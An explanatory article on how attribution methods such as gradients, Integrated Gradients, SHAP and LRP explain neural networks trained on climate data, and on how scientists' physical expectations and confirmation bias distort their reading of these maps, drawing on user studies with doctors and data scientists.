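# How scientists' expectations bias their reading of explainable AI, and why they are advised to use several methods

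## What does an attribution map show, and why do scientists use one?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of techniques for finding out how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Scientists who train neural networks on physical data mostly use these techniques to identify which inputs drove a prediction, and they tend to judge the answer by whether it makes physical sense. This test can mislead them, because an explanation can agree with known physics and still misdescribe the model, and a correct explanation can look wrong. Weather and climate researchers have discussed this problem more openly than most other scientists.

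An attribution map is a picture or table that gives each input a score for its part in one prediction. It is also commonly called a heatmap or relevance map. For a simple early study, *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) trained a small network to sort monthly world maps of sea-surface temperature into El Niño and La Niña months, the warm and cold phases of a natural swing in the tropical Pacific. The network correctly sorted all 168 months kept out of training. The researchers then computed an attribution map for each El Niño month, with a score at every grid point. Across 337 such months, the average score was high in the tropical Pacific and low nearly everywhere else, apart from a patch in the North Pacific.

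A climate scientist finds the result reassuring, since El Niño happens in the tropical Pacific. Toms and colleagues also took the labels from there, using an index that averages the temperature over one region of that ocean. They deliberately chose an easy task to check that the technique could find a known pattern before anyone used it to look for unknown ones.

Even if a network is always right, its accuracy doesn't show how it gets its answers. Training rewards any pattern that lowers the error, and the pattern may be a spurious correlation, as Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski note in *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones as predictors* (2026), a study of heavy rain in western Norway. Climate records are also short, so a network can fit chance patterns in them. Scientists therefore use an attribution map to check that a model is right for the right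 reasons and, if it isn't, to find the fault.

Toms and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use, in which the interpretation, rather than the prediction, could be the scientific result. If a network forecasts well and the map highlights a stretch of ocean that nobody had connected with the outcome, that stretch is worth investigating. Mengaldo (2025), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, builds a research programme on this idea. Mengaldo calls the data that a model relied on the "machine view" and compares it with the "human view", meaning existing knowledge. Scientists gain some trust in the model where the two agree, and try to work out why the model would rely on those data where they diverge. The programme needs the machine view to be accurate, and Mengaldo warns that practitioners tend to assume it is and are frequently wrong.

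The best-known case for explanation methods is *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience*, a comment in *Nature Geoscience* by Dramsch, Kuglitsch and colleagues (2025). It argues that models become harder to understand physically as they grow more complex, and that the resulting distrust can keep them out of use in critical situations such as natural hazards. It says explanation methods can build the missing trust. Dramsch and colleagues also surveyed researchers who work on natural hazards. According to Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German institute where several of them work, respondents wanted to build trust, gain insight from data and improve their systems, while those who didn't use explanation methods cited the effort, time and resources required. Uptake is low. *Unlocking the black box*, an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts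 (ECMWF), reports that 6.1% of research papers mention XAI, against 25.5% for AI in general. Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote the comment, compares XAI to a magnifying lens that lets people analyse data "through the 'eyes' of the model". This comparison makes the methods sound more neutral than they are, because each one computes a particular quantity.

### From a trained network to a map

An attribution map is usually a post hoc explanation, which means that a separate method explains the model's behaviour after training. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O’Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides such methods into two broad approaches. One changes the input and records what happens to the output. The other studies the trained network itself as a mathematical function.

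That function, written $f$, turns $d$ input numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, into one output number $f(x)$. In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, for example, Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) trained networks on the output of a simplified physical model of the tropical Pacific. Their networks take $d = 2{,}162$ inputs (four ocean quantities at each of 540 grid points, plus two numbers for the time of year), and $f(x)$ is the forecast sea-surface temperature anomaly in the eastern Pacific some months ahead.

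The simplest score for input $i$, here written $A_i$, is the gradient:

$$A_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The right-hand side is the sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ alone changes slightly. Meteorologists knew this quantity long before they had neural networks. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that it is the counterpart of adjoint sensitivity, which traces a feature of a physics-based forecast back to the starting conditions.

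Attribution is a different quantity: how much of the output, relative to some reference, to credit to each input. Input×Gradient is the simplest method of this type. It multiplies the gradient by the value of the input:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Hui and colleagues use a simple model to show how much the two quantities can differ. The model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, with inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, so the output is 2. The gradient scores are $1$ and $-1$, because raising the second input would lower the output. The Input×Gradient scores are $1$ and $1$, because the second input is negative, so it raised the output. Both sets of scores are correct, but a reader who concludes from a negative patch on a sensitivity map that the region lowered the forecast has misread the map.

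An attribution method measures each contribution against a reference input, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain the need for a baseline by analogy with blame. When we blame an outcome on a cause, we compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline for a photograph might be a black image, while climate scientists often use the average state. Input×Gradient always uses an input of all zeros, which is the average state if the scientist has first subtracted the mean from the data. Other methods let the user choose the baseline, and that choice can change the map.

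A derivative at a single point can miss a good deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises one-for-one with its only input until the input reaches 1, and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, and so is Input×Gradient, although the input has plainly raised the output from 0 to 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, collects the derivative along the whole route from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

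$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position on the straight line from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the input ($\alpha = 1$). The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is how far input $i$ has moved from its baseline value. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

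SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, shares out the same difference by another rule. It borrows Shapley values from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players. The inputs are the players, and an "absent" input takes its baseline value:

$$A_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\Big[f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\Big]$$

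$N$ is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset $S$ that leaves out input $i$. The bars mean the number of members in a set, and the exclamation mark is the factorial, the number of ways to order that many things. $f_S(x)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and all the others have baseline values. The square bracket is the change in output when input $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Each input's score is therefore the average change in output when it is added, with the inputs added in random order.

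Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the actual input is $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. If we change the inputs one at a time, the output rises only when we make the second change. Each input comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of one half. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and so determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

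Exact Shapley values are impossible to compute in practice for most physical data. The 2,162 inputs in Hui and colleagues' study, for example, have more than $10^{650}$ subsets to evaluate. Software approximates the values instead, and the version they used averages over 1,024 baseline states drawn from the training data.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the El Niño maps of Toms and colleagues, works backwards through the network. It starts with the value of one output node and splits that value among the nodes of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer down to the input grid. There are several rules for splitting the value, and Toms and colleagues chose ones that preserve the total and, until the last step to the grid, pass back only positive contributions. Their maps therefore have no negative scores, but a high score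 doesn't prove that a region counted towards El Niño. As Higgs and colleagues note, a rule that passes back only positive contributions discards the distinction between supporting and opposing evidence.

Occlusion works without access to the inside of the network. The user covers one patch of the input with a neutral value, which serves as the baseline, and runs the network again to measure how much the output changes. The user then does the same for the next patch.

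### Three questions that look like one

A scientist who sees that the tropical Pacific is bright on an attribution map will probably say that the region matters. This could mean that the region affects what happens in nature, that the model uses it, or that the method highlights it. These are separate questions, but a single map seems to answer them all.

Hui and colleagues compared what their network responded to with what the ocean typically looks like before El Niño. They averaged the conditions ten months before the peak of the strongest El Niño events in their simulated ocean, then compared that average with the explanation of the network's forecast for one extreme event. Ocean currents made up 54.5% of the explanation, measured by squared scores. But the pattern of currents in the explanation only weakly resembled the average pattern, with a similarity of 0.33 on a scale where 1 means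 identical and 0 means unrelated. They conclude that the network's forecast responds strongly to these currents even though the currents are not typical of the run-up to El Niño. Someone who read the map as a picture of the ocean would wrongly believe that they were typical.

The North Pacific patch in the older study shows how the third question arises. Toms and colleagues suggest that the patch may reflect a well-known correlation between that region and the tropical signal. That's reasonable, but a correlation in nature doesn't establish that the network relies on North Pacific temperatures. How the map is drawn also matters. In the last step back to the grid, their rule divides the scores according to the network's squared weights alone, so the temperature at a grid point does not directly affect that point's share. Another rule could produce a different map for the same network and month.

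Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility, which some studies call alignment, is the degree to which it matches what a person expects. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software, similarly distinguishes how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning from how convincing people find it. Judging plausibility means comparing the map with the reader's expectations, not with the model, and a scientist's expectations are largely beliefs about nature. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as dependent on the user's knowledge and bias, and notes that neither property implies the other.

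An explanation can be convincing without reflecting how a model reached its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* imagines a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and suggests that this may be the worst case of all. The opposite case, which gets less attention, is a map that looks absurd because it faithfully shows that the network has learned a silly shortcut. Scientists need maps like this to find faults and to discover anything new, and they would lose them if they discarded every map that looked wrong.

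### The missing answer key

It is hard to measure an explanation's faithfulness directly instead of judging its plausibility. Scientists can compare a forecast with the weather that follows, but they have no similar observation to compare an explanation with. Knowledge of physics doesn't fill this gap, because it describes the ocean, and the network may have learned something else.

Looking inside the network doesn't help much either. The individual steps are simple arithmetic, as Toms and colleagues say, and all of them can be inspected. But each network in the study by Hui and colleagues has more than 200,000 trained parameters, and there is no agreed way to reduce them to one score per input. The lack of an agreed definition of credit is arguably a bigger problem than size. People can fully understand the rule "take the smaller of two inputs" and still defend two different ways of dividing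 the credit between the inputs. Until someone specifies which quantity they want, there is no single correct map to compare with.

When an attribution map looks odd, the model or the method may be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated these two causes from each other or from side effects of the test itself. One popular test scrambles the input features with the highest scores and checks whether the output drops. But the output may drop only because the scrambled input looks like nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore turned to axioms, general properties that any attribution ought to have. Under one axiom, if the input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a nonzero score. Most researchers still use indirect tests of faithfulness, and *Enhancing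 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

The exceptions are artificial systems whose governing equations researchers know exactly. Higgs and colleagues use a chaotic system with only three variables and compute from its equations what the scores would be for the true physics. They stress that even in this system, each set of reference scores is correct only for the type of method it was built to match. Nobody has the exact equations for the real ocean and atmosphere, so scientists rely on expert judgement about what looks physically reasonable.

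## How do a scientist's expectations shape the reading of a map?

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, give two reasons why scientists shouldn't trust a map just because it looks physically reasonable. First, a map can look plausible without being faithful to the model. Second, whether a map makes sense to a scientist depends on how they already understand the problem, so two scientists can judge the same map of a complicated system differently. Higgs and colleagues repeated both points in 2026.

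Ten oceanographers could discuss a map until they all approved of it, but their approval wouldn't show that the map was faithful to the model.

Even researchers who have warned against judging a map by their expectations find the habit hard to drop. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to count atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour, in snapshots of a simulated atmosphere. Experts had marked where the rivers were, but the researchers declined to treat those marks as the correct explanation, since the network might use patterns elsewhere. One method then produced a map whose bright areas lined up closely with the marked rivers, and the researchers concluded that the network had based its answer on winds associated with the rivers. They had better grounds than most for trusting the map, because they had first tried the methods on an artificial problem with a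 known answer, but they still relied partly on the match with the experts' marks.

### Claims that cannot fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trace much of the trouble to claims that no observation could contradict. Their example of a very weak hypothesis is that neurons which respond to particular features are the "foundation" of a network's function. Nobody can say what would make this false. A strong version predicts that switching off the neurons that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective those neurons were. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, and specifies which result would favour the rival.

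Claims about attribution maps also vary in how easily they can be proved wrong. Almost any map is compatible with the claim that "the network has learned realistic physics." It is easier to test a prediction that at least half the total score in El Niño months will fall in the tropical Pacific, and that the share will be much smaller for an untrained copy of the network.

Leavitt and Morcos argue that a vivid graphic can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate, and that inspecting such graphics by eye can become a "Rorschach test" that reinforces researchers' biases. They regard intuition as the proper starting point for a hypothesis, but say researchers too often stop there. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), researchers in some newer work on causes and mechanisms inside networks more often state hypotheses that could fail,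 though these are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

### Confirmation bias

Psychologists were studying how people test their own ideas decades before neural networks had attribution maps. The best-known experiment appears in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students proposed other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

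The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Only six students got it right at their first announcement, while 22 announced a wrong rule first and one never announced any. The most common wrong answer was "increasing by two". A student with that idea might try 6, 8, 10, learn that it fits, and could keep trying such sets without discovering the mistake. The six successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, and for every set that fitted the reasons they had written down, they tried about 1.8 that didn't. The 22 who were wrong at first tried fewer than four sets, with about 0.24 that didn't fit their reasons for every one that did. Three students who were told their rule was wrong announced it again in different words.

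Klayman and Ha (1987) show in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that it is often bad advice to tell scientists to look mainly at cases where their theory predicts nothing. They call the students' approach a positive test strategy, which means examining cases where you expect to find the property of interest. Such a test can still prove you wrong. It couldn't in Wason's experiment only because every set of numbers that increases by two also fits the actual rule, which was that the numbers increase.

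Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all cases have the property, and that the hypothesis picks out a group of the same size but gets some members wrong. If $m$ is the fraction of all cases that it wrongly includes, it must also wrongly leave out a fraction $m$. The chance of exposing an error is then

$$\frac{m}{p} \ \text{ for a case inside the group,} \qquad \frac{m}{1-p} \ \text{ for a case outside it.}$$

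When the property is rare, the cases inside the group are the better test. Klayman and Ha use the example of meteorologists who want to know which weather conditions produce tornadoes. If tornadoes occurred in 1% of cases, visiting a place where the theory predicts one would be 99 times as likely to expose an error as visiting a place where it doesn't, so meteorologists who chase predicted tornadoes are not protecting their theory.

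An analyst who looks for a bright tropical Pacific in El Niño months is also making a positive test, which is fine as long as the test can fail. This one may not be able to, because Input×Gradient scores grow with the size of the anomaly, and the tropical Pacific has large anomalies in El Niño months almost by definition. The region could look bright whether the network relies on it heavily or hardly at all, which would leave the analyst in the same position as Wason's students.

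In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the field, Nickerson (1998) uses the term for both seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes. People give more weight to evidence that supports their view, and they are more likely to try to discredit or explain away evidence against it. In one study he describes, children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether they favoured the theory in question. People can do this without intending to or noticing. Nickerson also distinguishes a motivated form of the bias, in which people defend a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated form, which appears even when they have no stake in the answer. A climate scientist can therefore be biased without having anything to gain from a particular finding about the tropical Pacific.

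Biased weighing is arguably harder to correct than a biased search. If an analyst has looked only at El Niño months, a colleague can ask for the others, but more maps won't help an analyst who has seen them all and explains away the ones that don't fit their expectations.

Nickerson also notes that people often ask how well an observation fits their hypothesis but forget to ask how well it fits the alternative. Nickerson calls an observation diagnostic only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. A map that would look the same whether or not the network had learned the physics is not diagnostic, however well it matches the textbook.

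### User bias and physical-prior bias

A scientist's physical prior is what they already believe about which physical processes produce the outcome. Physical-prior bias is the mistake of treating a match between a map and this belief as proof that the map is faithful, or a mismatch as proof that it isn't. User bias is broader and covers any effect of a reader's expectations, habits or interests on how they choose, read or report an explanation. Someone who always uses SHAP because the software is already installed, or who prefers smooth maps because they print well, has a user bias unrelated to physics.

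Physical-prior bias also differs from confirmation bias, although the two often occur together. A scientist could apply the test of physical sense evenly, accepting every map that agrees with the textbook and rejecting every map that doesn't, and still be mistaken about what the textbook can test. Confirmation bias can favour maps that make no physical sense. A sceptic who is sure that neural networks only learn shortcuts may accept such a map as readily as an enthusiast accepts a plausible one.

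### Where expectation enters

An analyst who has trained a network to forecast El Niño may expect the tropical Pacific to matter most. That expectation can affect the result before any map exists, through the choice of inputs. If the analyst supplies only Pacific temperatures, no map can show that the Indian Ocean matters. The form of the data also matters. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every input to a trained network and adjusted the network so that all its predictions stayed the same. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and most versions of LRP then gave maps very different from the originals. Converting temperatures from kelvin to Celsius is the same kind of shift, so an analyst who dislikes a map can clean up the data in good faith and get a different one.

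Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that researchers have defined a good explanation in many different ways, and that a single method can give different results depending on its settings or on who wrote the software. Few users know all the settings. An analyst who tries several combinations will probably feel that the one producing a familiar pattern is working properly. Picking a favourite from many maps also has statistical consequences.

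What the map shows depends on the baseline. Scores measured from the average state of the ocean show what made this month unusual, while scores measured from a typical La Niña state show what separates the two phases. Both baselines are reasonable. But when the baseline is the average, Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any place whose temperature is average, even if the network treats a normal temperature there as informative. An analyst who assumes that regions with average temperatures don't matter will therefore see nothing on the map to contradict that assumption.

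Analysts often average maps over many cases, as Toms and colleagues did. Averaging removes noise, but it can hide the months in which the network behaved oddly. If a region raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, the scores can cancel. Taking absolute values first prevents this but discards the sign. Higgs and colleagues combine absolute values for some of their plots, and they note that the families of methods they compare differ most sharply in sign.

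Even an analyst who has computed every map has to choose which to print. Correct forecasts of strong events make good figures, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that people can cherry-pick such cases without meaning to. Mamalakis and colleagues recommend explaining the classes that the network rejected as well as the one it chose, which at least widens the selection. The analyst must also choose a colour scale. Mamalakis and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute score before plotting it, which makes patterns easy to compare but gives every map with a nonzero score a spot at full intensity, even if all its scores are tiny. A cut-off that hides faint scores can make a scattered pattern look neat.

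Finally, expectations affect when an analyst stops checking. An analyst who expects the tropical Pacific to matter will put a map that highlights it into the paper. If the map highlights the Southern Ocean instead, the analyst will look for a bug in the code, try another baseline or retrain the network. Each of these checks is sensible, and some will find real faults. But if the analyst keeps checking until a map looks right and then stops, the final map will look right whatever the network does. This bias is easy to miss because each choice is reasonable.

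### Two errors that lead to the same belief

A scientist may accept a map that is plausible but unfaithful to the model. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, imagine a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. Some of the explanations highlight fat in the liver. Fatty liver is a known metabolic condition, so the clinician recognises it and may assume that the model detects it too, but highlighting in the right place doesn't establish that.

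A bright patch can end up in the right place by accident in several ways. *Feature salience* (2026) suggests that many convincing maps may succeed because the important object also stands out visually, as a lesion often does on a brain scan. In an extreme case, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), attribution methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights. The paper takes its name from a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

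The opposite error is to reject a faithful map because it is surprising. This is harder to catch because the analyst doesn't publish the rejected map, so readers of the paper can't criticise it.

Both errors typically push the analyst towards the same conclusion. An analyst who accepts an unfaithful map highlighting the tropical Pacific comes to believe that the network uses that region, and rejecting a faithful map highlighting the Southern Ocean lets them keep that belief. The errors therefore don't cancel out over many studies, as random mistakes might.

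Bove and colleagues note that an unfaithful explanation can also lead someone to reject the whole system. A scientist who believed an absurd but unfaithful map might discard a good network.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a probability of 0.7 that a model uses the expected physics, and a probability of 0.6 that the attribution map is faithful, with neither affecting the other. If the map is faithful, it looks right with probability 0.9 when the model uses the physics and 0.1 when it doesn't. If the map is unfaithful, it looks right half the time regardless. Out of 1,000 studies like this, the scientist should expect the following:

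| | Map looks right | Map looks wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faithful map, model uses the physics | 378 | 42 | 420 |
| Faithful map, model doesn't use the physics | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Unfaithful map, model uses the physics | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Unfaithful map, model doesn't use the physics | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| All studies | 596 | 404 | 1,000 |

The map looks right in 596 studies, and the model uses the expected physics in 518 of those (378 + 140), so a map that looks right should raise belief from 0.70 to 518/596, or about 0.87. The map looks wrong in 404 studies, and the model still uses the expected physics in 182 of those, so a map that looks wrong should lower belief to 182/404, or about 0.45.

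Both errors are common here. About a third of the right-looking maps (200 of 596) are unfaithful, and about half of the wrong-looking maps (204 of 404) are faithful. Of those 204 faithful maps, 162 come from models that don't use the expected physics, so a scientist who discards every wrong-looking map would miss 162 correct warnings.

Before the scientist sees a map, the two possible results balance exactly:

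$$0.596 \times 0.87 + 0.404 \times 0.45 \approx 0.70$$

The average is the belief the scientist started with, and this isn't a coincidence of the numbers. It follows from the rules of probability. Write $U$ for "the model uses the expected physics" and $R$ for "the map looks right". Then

$$P(U) = P(R)\,P(U \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(U \mid \text{not } R)$$

whatever values anyone puts in. If a good result would raise belief, a bad result has to lower it.

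Now consider a reader who trusts the method only when the map pleases. When the map looks right, this reader treats it as certainly faithful and looks only at the 396 faithful maps in that column. In 378 of them the model uses the physics, so belief jumps to about 0.95. When the map looks wrong, the reader blames the method, ignores the map and stays at 0.70. The average is now

$$0.596 \times 0.95 + 0.404 \times 0.70 \approx 0.85$$

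Before anyone computes a map, this reader can predict that their belief will rise by about 0.15 on average, which is a sign of bias. If they expect an honest reading of the evidence to leave their belief at 0.85 on average, it should already be 0.85. If 0.70 is the right belief now, the expected rise comes from the reader's policy of counting good results and excusing bad ones, rather than from the map.

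The policy also makes readers overconfident. In the 1,000 studies, 700 models use the expected physics, but these readers would end up with an average confidence of 85% that a model does. They let the map count as evidence for the expected physics but never against it, which is the fault that Leavitt and Morcos find in unfalsifiable claims.

### Isn't it rational to use what one knows?

A scientist might reply that one should trust a method less when its output looks absurd. If a thermometer reads 80°C in the North Atlantic, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken. Decades of oceanography are evidence that a scientist should use when reading a map.

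This is right, and the calculation already allows for it. Prior knowledge supplies the starting belief of 0.7 and the judgement about which maps look right. It also justifies trusting a map more when it looks right. The probability that the map is faithful rises from 0.60 to 396/596, or about 0.66, if it looks right, and falls to 204/404, or about 0.50, if it looks wrong. The biased reader changes this probability in the correct direction but by far more than the evidence supports, raising it to 1 if the map looks right and lowering it to 0 if it looks wrong.

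Someone with complete faith in the method, whatever it produces, also goes to 0.95 after a right-looking map, but falls to 42/204, or about 0.21, after a wrong-looking one. This person expects a right-looking map with probability 0.66, so the average belief after seeing a map is 0.70, the same as before. He or she overrates the method, perhaps badly, but can still change his or her mind after a single wrong-looking map. Someone who thinks attribution maps are worthless stays at 0.70 in both cases, which is also consistent. Belief rises predictably only when a reader trusts right-looking maps completely but treats wrong-looking ones as worthless.

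Analysts can prevent the switch by deciding what will count as a failure before they look. Cinà and colleagues propose writing each expectation as a rule with a condition and a prediction, then scoring how well the explanations fit it. In one experiment, they trained a network to say whether the red shape in a picture was big or small compared with its neighbours. One hypothesis was that whenever the network answered correctly, at least 10% of the total SHAP score would fall on the red shape. Such a rule leaves much less room for excuses than a glance at a heatmap. However, it measures whether the explanations behave as predicted, so the analyst still needs a separate reason to think that SHAP describes the network faithfully.

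What a reader knows about the method should also affect how much weight a map gets. In the example, an unfaithful map looks right half the time. Suppose instead that the method tends to highlight places with large anomalies, which are also the places scientists expect to see, so an unfaithful map looks right 80% of the time. A right-looking map then raises belief to only 0.84 instead of 0.87, and nearly half of the right-looking maps are unfaithful. A wrong-looking map lowers belief to about 0.35 instead of 0.45. When a method tends to produce right-looking maps, a reader should therefore pay more attention to the wrong-looking ones, which a biased reader throws away.

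## What have experiments with experts and practitioners found?

The biased reader in the worked example was invented. To test whether real people read explanations that way, an experimenter has to vary how faithful the explanation is to the model separately from how well it matches what the reader expects. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues did this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students.

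### Doctors, students and butterflies

Participants decided whether to recommend or reject a series of image classifiers. In one task, the classifiers distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which doctors learn to do at medical school and computer science students don't. The other two tasks used butterflies. In one, the classifiers separated male monarchs from females, and the researchers taught only the students the difference. In the other, the classifiers separated monarchs from the similar-looking viceroys, and the researchers taught everyone the difference. This let the researchers compare newly trained experts with existing ones.

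Each task had four images. Participants first classified an image themselves, then saw an explanation of the model's prediction, made up of highlighted regions and a number called the F-score. They then rated the model on a five-point scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers told them that every model was 97% accurate and that a different model made the prediction for each image.

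The researchers used no actual models and drew the highlighting by hand. Aligned explanations marked the relevant part of the picture, and unaligned ones marked something irrelevant. The researchers conveyed faithfulness through an F-score from 0 to 1, which they set either very high or very low (0.95 or 0.05, for example). Computing such a score for a real explanation would involve treating the explanation as a small model, altering the image slightly in many ways, and counting how often the small model and the network give the same or a similar output. Each task included all four combinations of high or low score and aligned or unaligned highlighting.

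The table shows how much average trust rose when only one of the two features changed. Asterisks mark the results that Han and colleagues count as statistically significant.

| Group and task | Effect of aligned highlighting, high F-score | Effect of aligned highlighting, low F-score | Effect of high F-score, aligned highlighting | Effect of high F-score, unaligned highlighting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
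| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students, butterfly sexes (taught) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, butterfly sexes (not taught) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on alignment and laypeople on faithfulness. The participants' comments fit this account. One doctor wrote that the heatmaps were "more important than any F value stats", while a student, unable to tell whether the highlighting was right, relied on the score for the lungs.

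### How much of this is bias?

The results for low F-scores show the medical counterpart of physical-prior bias. An explanation with a score of 0.05 gives almost no information about the model, so whether its highlighting matches the anatomy should hardly affect doctors' trust. Matching highlighting still raised their trust by 1.11 points. The largest number in the table, 1.81, isn't evidence of a mistake, because explanations with high scores describe the model well. A doctor who sees one highlight the wrong part of the lung has good reason to reject the model.

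The doctors didn't ignore the score completely, since alignment had only about three-fifths as much effect when the score was low. In terms of the worked example, they adjusted their trust in the explanation in the right direction, but not enough.

After a short lesson on butterfly wings, the students behaved much like the doctors. Aligned highlighting with a low score raised their trust by 1.05 points when they judged the sex of butterflies, although the same students had hardly responded to highlighting on the X-rays. This makes it unlikely that the result comes from a general difference between doctors and programmers. It also suggests that "expert bias" is a slightly misleading name, because people seem to start judging an explanation by its match with the right answer as soon as they know what the right answer looks like.

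The claim about laypeople is much weaker. It rests on a single significant result, from doctors who hadn't learned to tell the butterfly sexes apart. On the X-rays, the students' response to the F-score was small and not significant. The doctors' response was larger (0.82 against 0.32 when the highlighting was aligned) but also not significant. The X-ray data are therefore not evidence that the students paid more attention to faithfulness than the doctors did.

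Han and colleagues ran 36 tests and corrected for this by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 36. They report the result as 0.0001, but it is about 0.0014. The asterisks marking their significant results fit the correct figure, and at 0.0001 the one significant result for laypeople would disappear. Some test statistics also appear to have been copied by mistake, because those for the doctors' two alignment effects on X-rays match those for one of the groups in the monarch and viceroy task to two decimal places, although the average effects differ.

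The researchers also say that they kept laypeople in the analysis only if they had classified all four images wrongly. Someone guessing would get all four wrong about one time in 16, but the reported p-values imply that about 20 of the 22 doctors passed this filter when classifying butterflies by sex. Either nearly all of them swapped the sexes, or the researchers used a different filter from the one they describe.

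Even with these problems, alignment has a large effect on people who know the subject, and the effect appears in every such group. How far this applies to real attribution maps is less clear. Participants were shown a number for how faithful each explanation was, but a scientist with a real map usually has no such number. The bias could be worse in practice, because the scientist has even less evidence to weigh against a map that looks right.

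### When the reader knows the tools

The doctors knew their subject but had no special training in machine learning. Data scientists usually have that training but lack the subject knowledge, and they might read explanations more critically. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in two stages in *Interpreting Interpretability*.

Researchers first watched 11 data scientists and other machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company explore a model that predicted people's incomes from 1994 US census data. They had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. Five participants used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, a type of model simple enough to plot directly.

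Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One of the others saw the odd spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The second stage was a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real explanations. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. If people can recognise a bad explanation by whether it makes sense, the two groups should have rated the explanations differently.

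The two groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable, and equally willing to deploy the model. Few people in either group voiced any suspicion. One person who saw scrambled SHAP plots said that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and being white pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". People could tell a story like this about almost any list of features, so checking whether the explanations made sense was unlikely to expose the fault.

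The scrambling's one effect was to lower people's confidence that the model was reasonable. Kaur and colleagues find this reassuring because it means that the mere presence of a plot doesn't satisfy people. But the model hadn't changed, and the fault was in the explanation. Participants were therefore doubting the wrong thing, though they had no easy way to know this.

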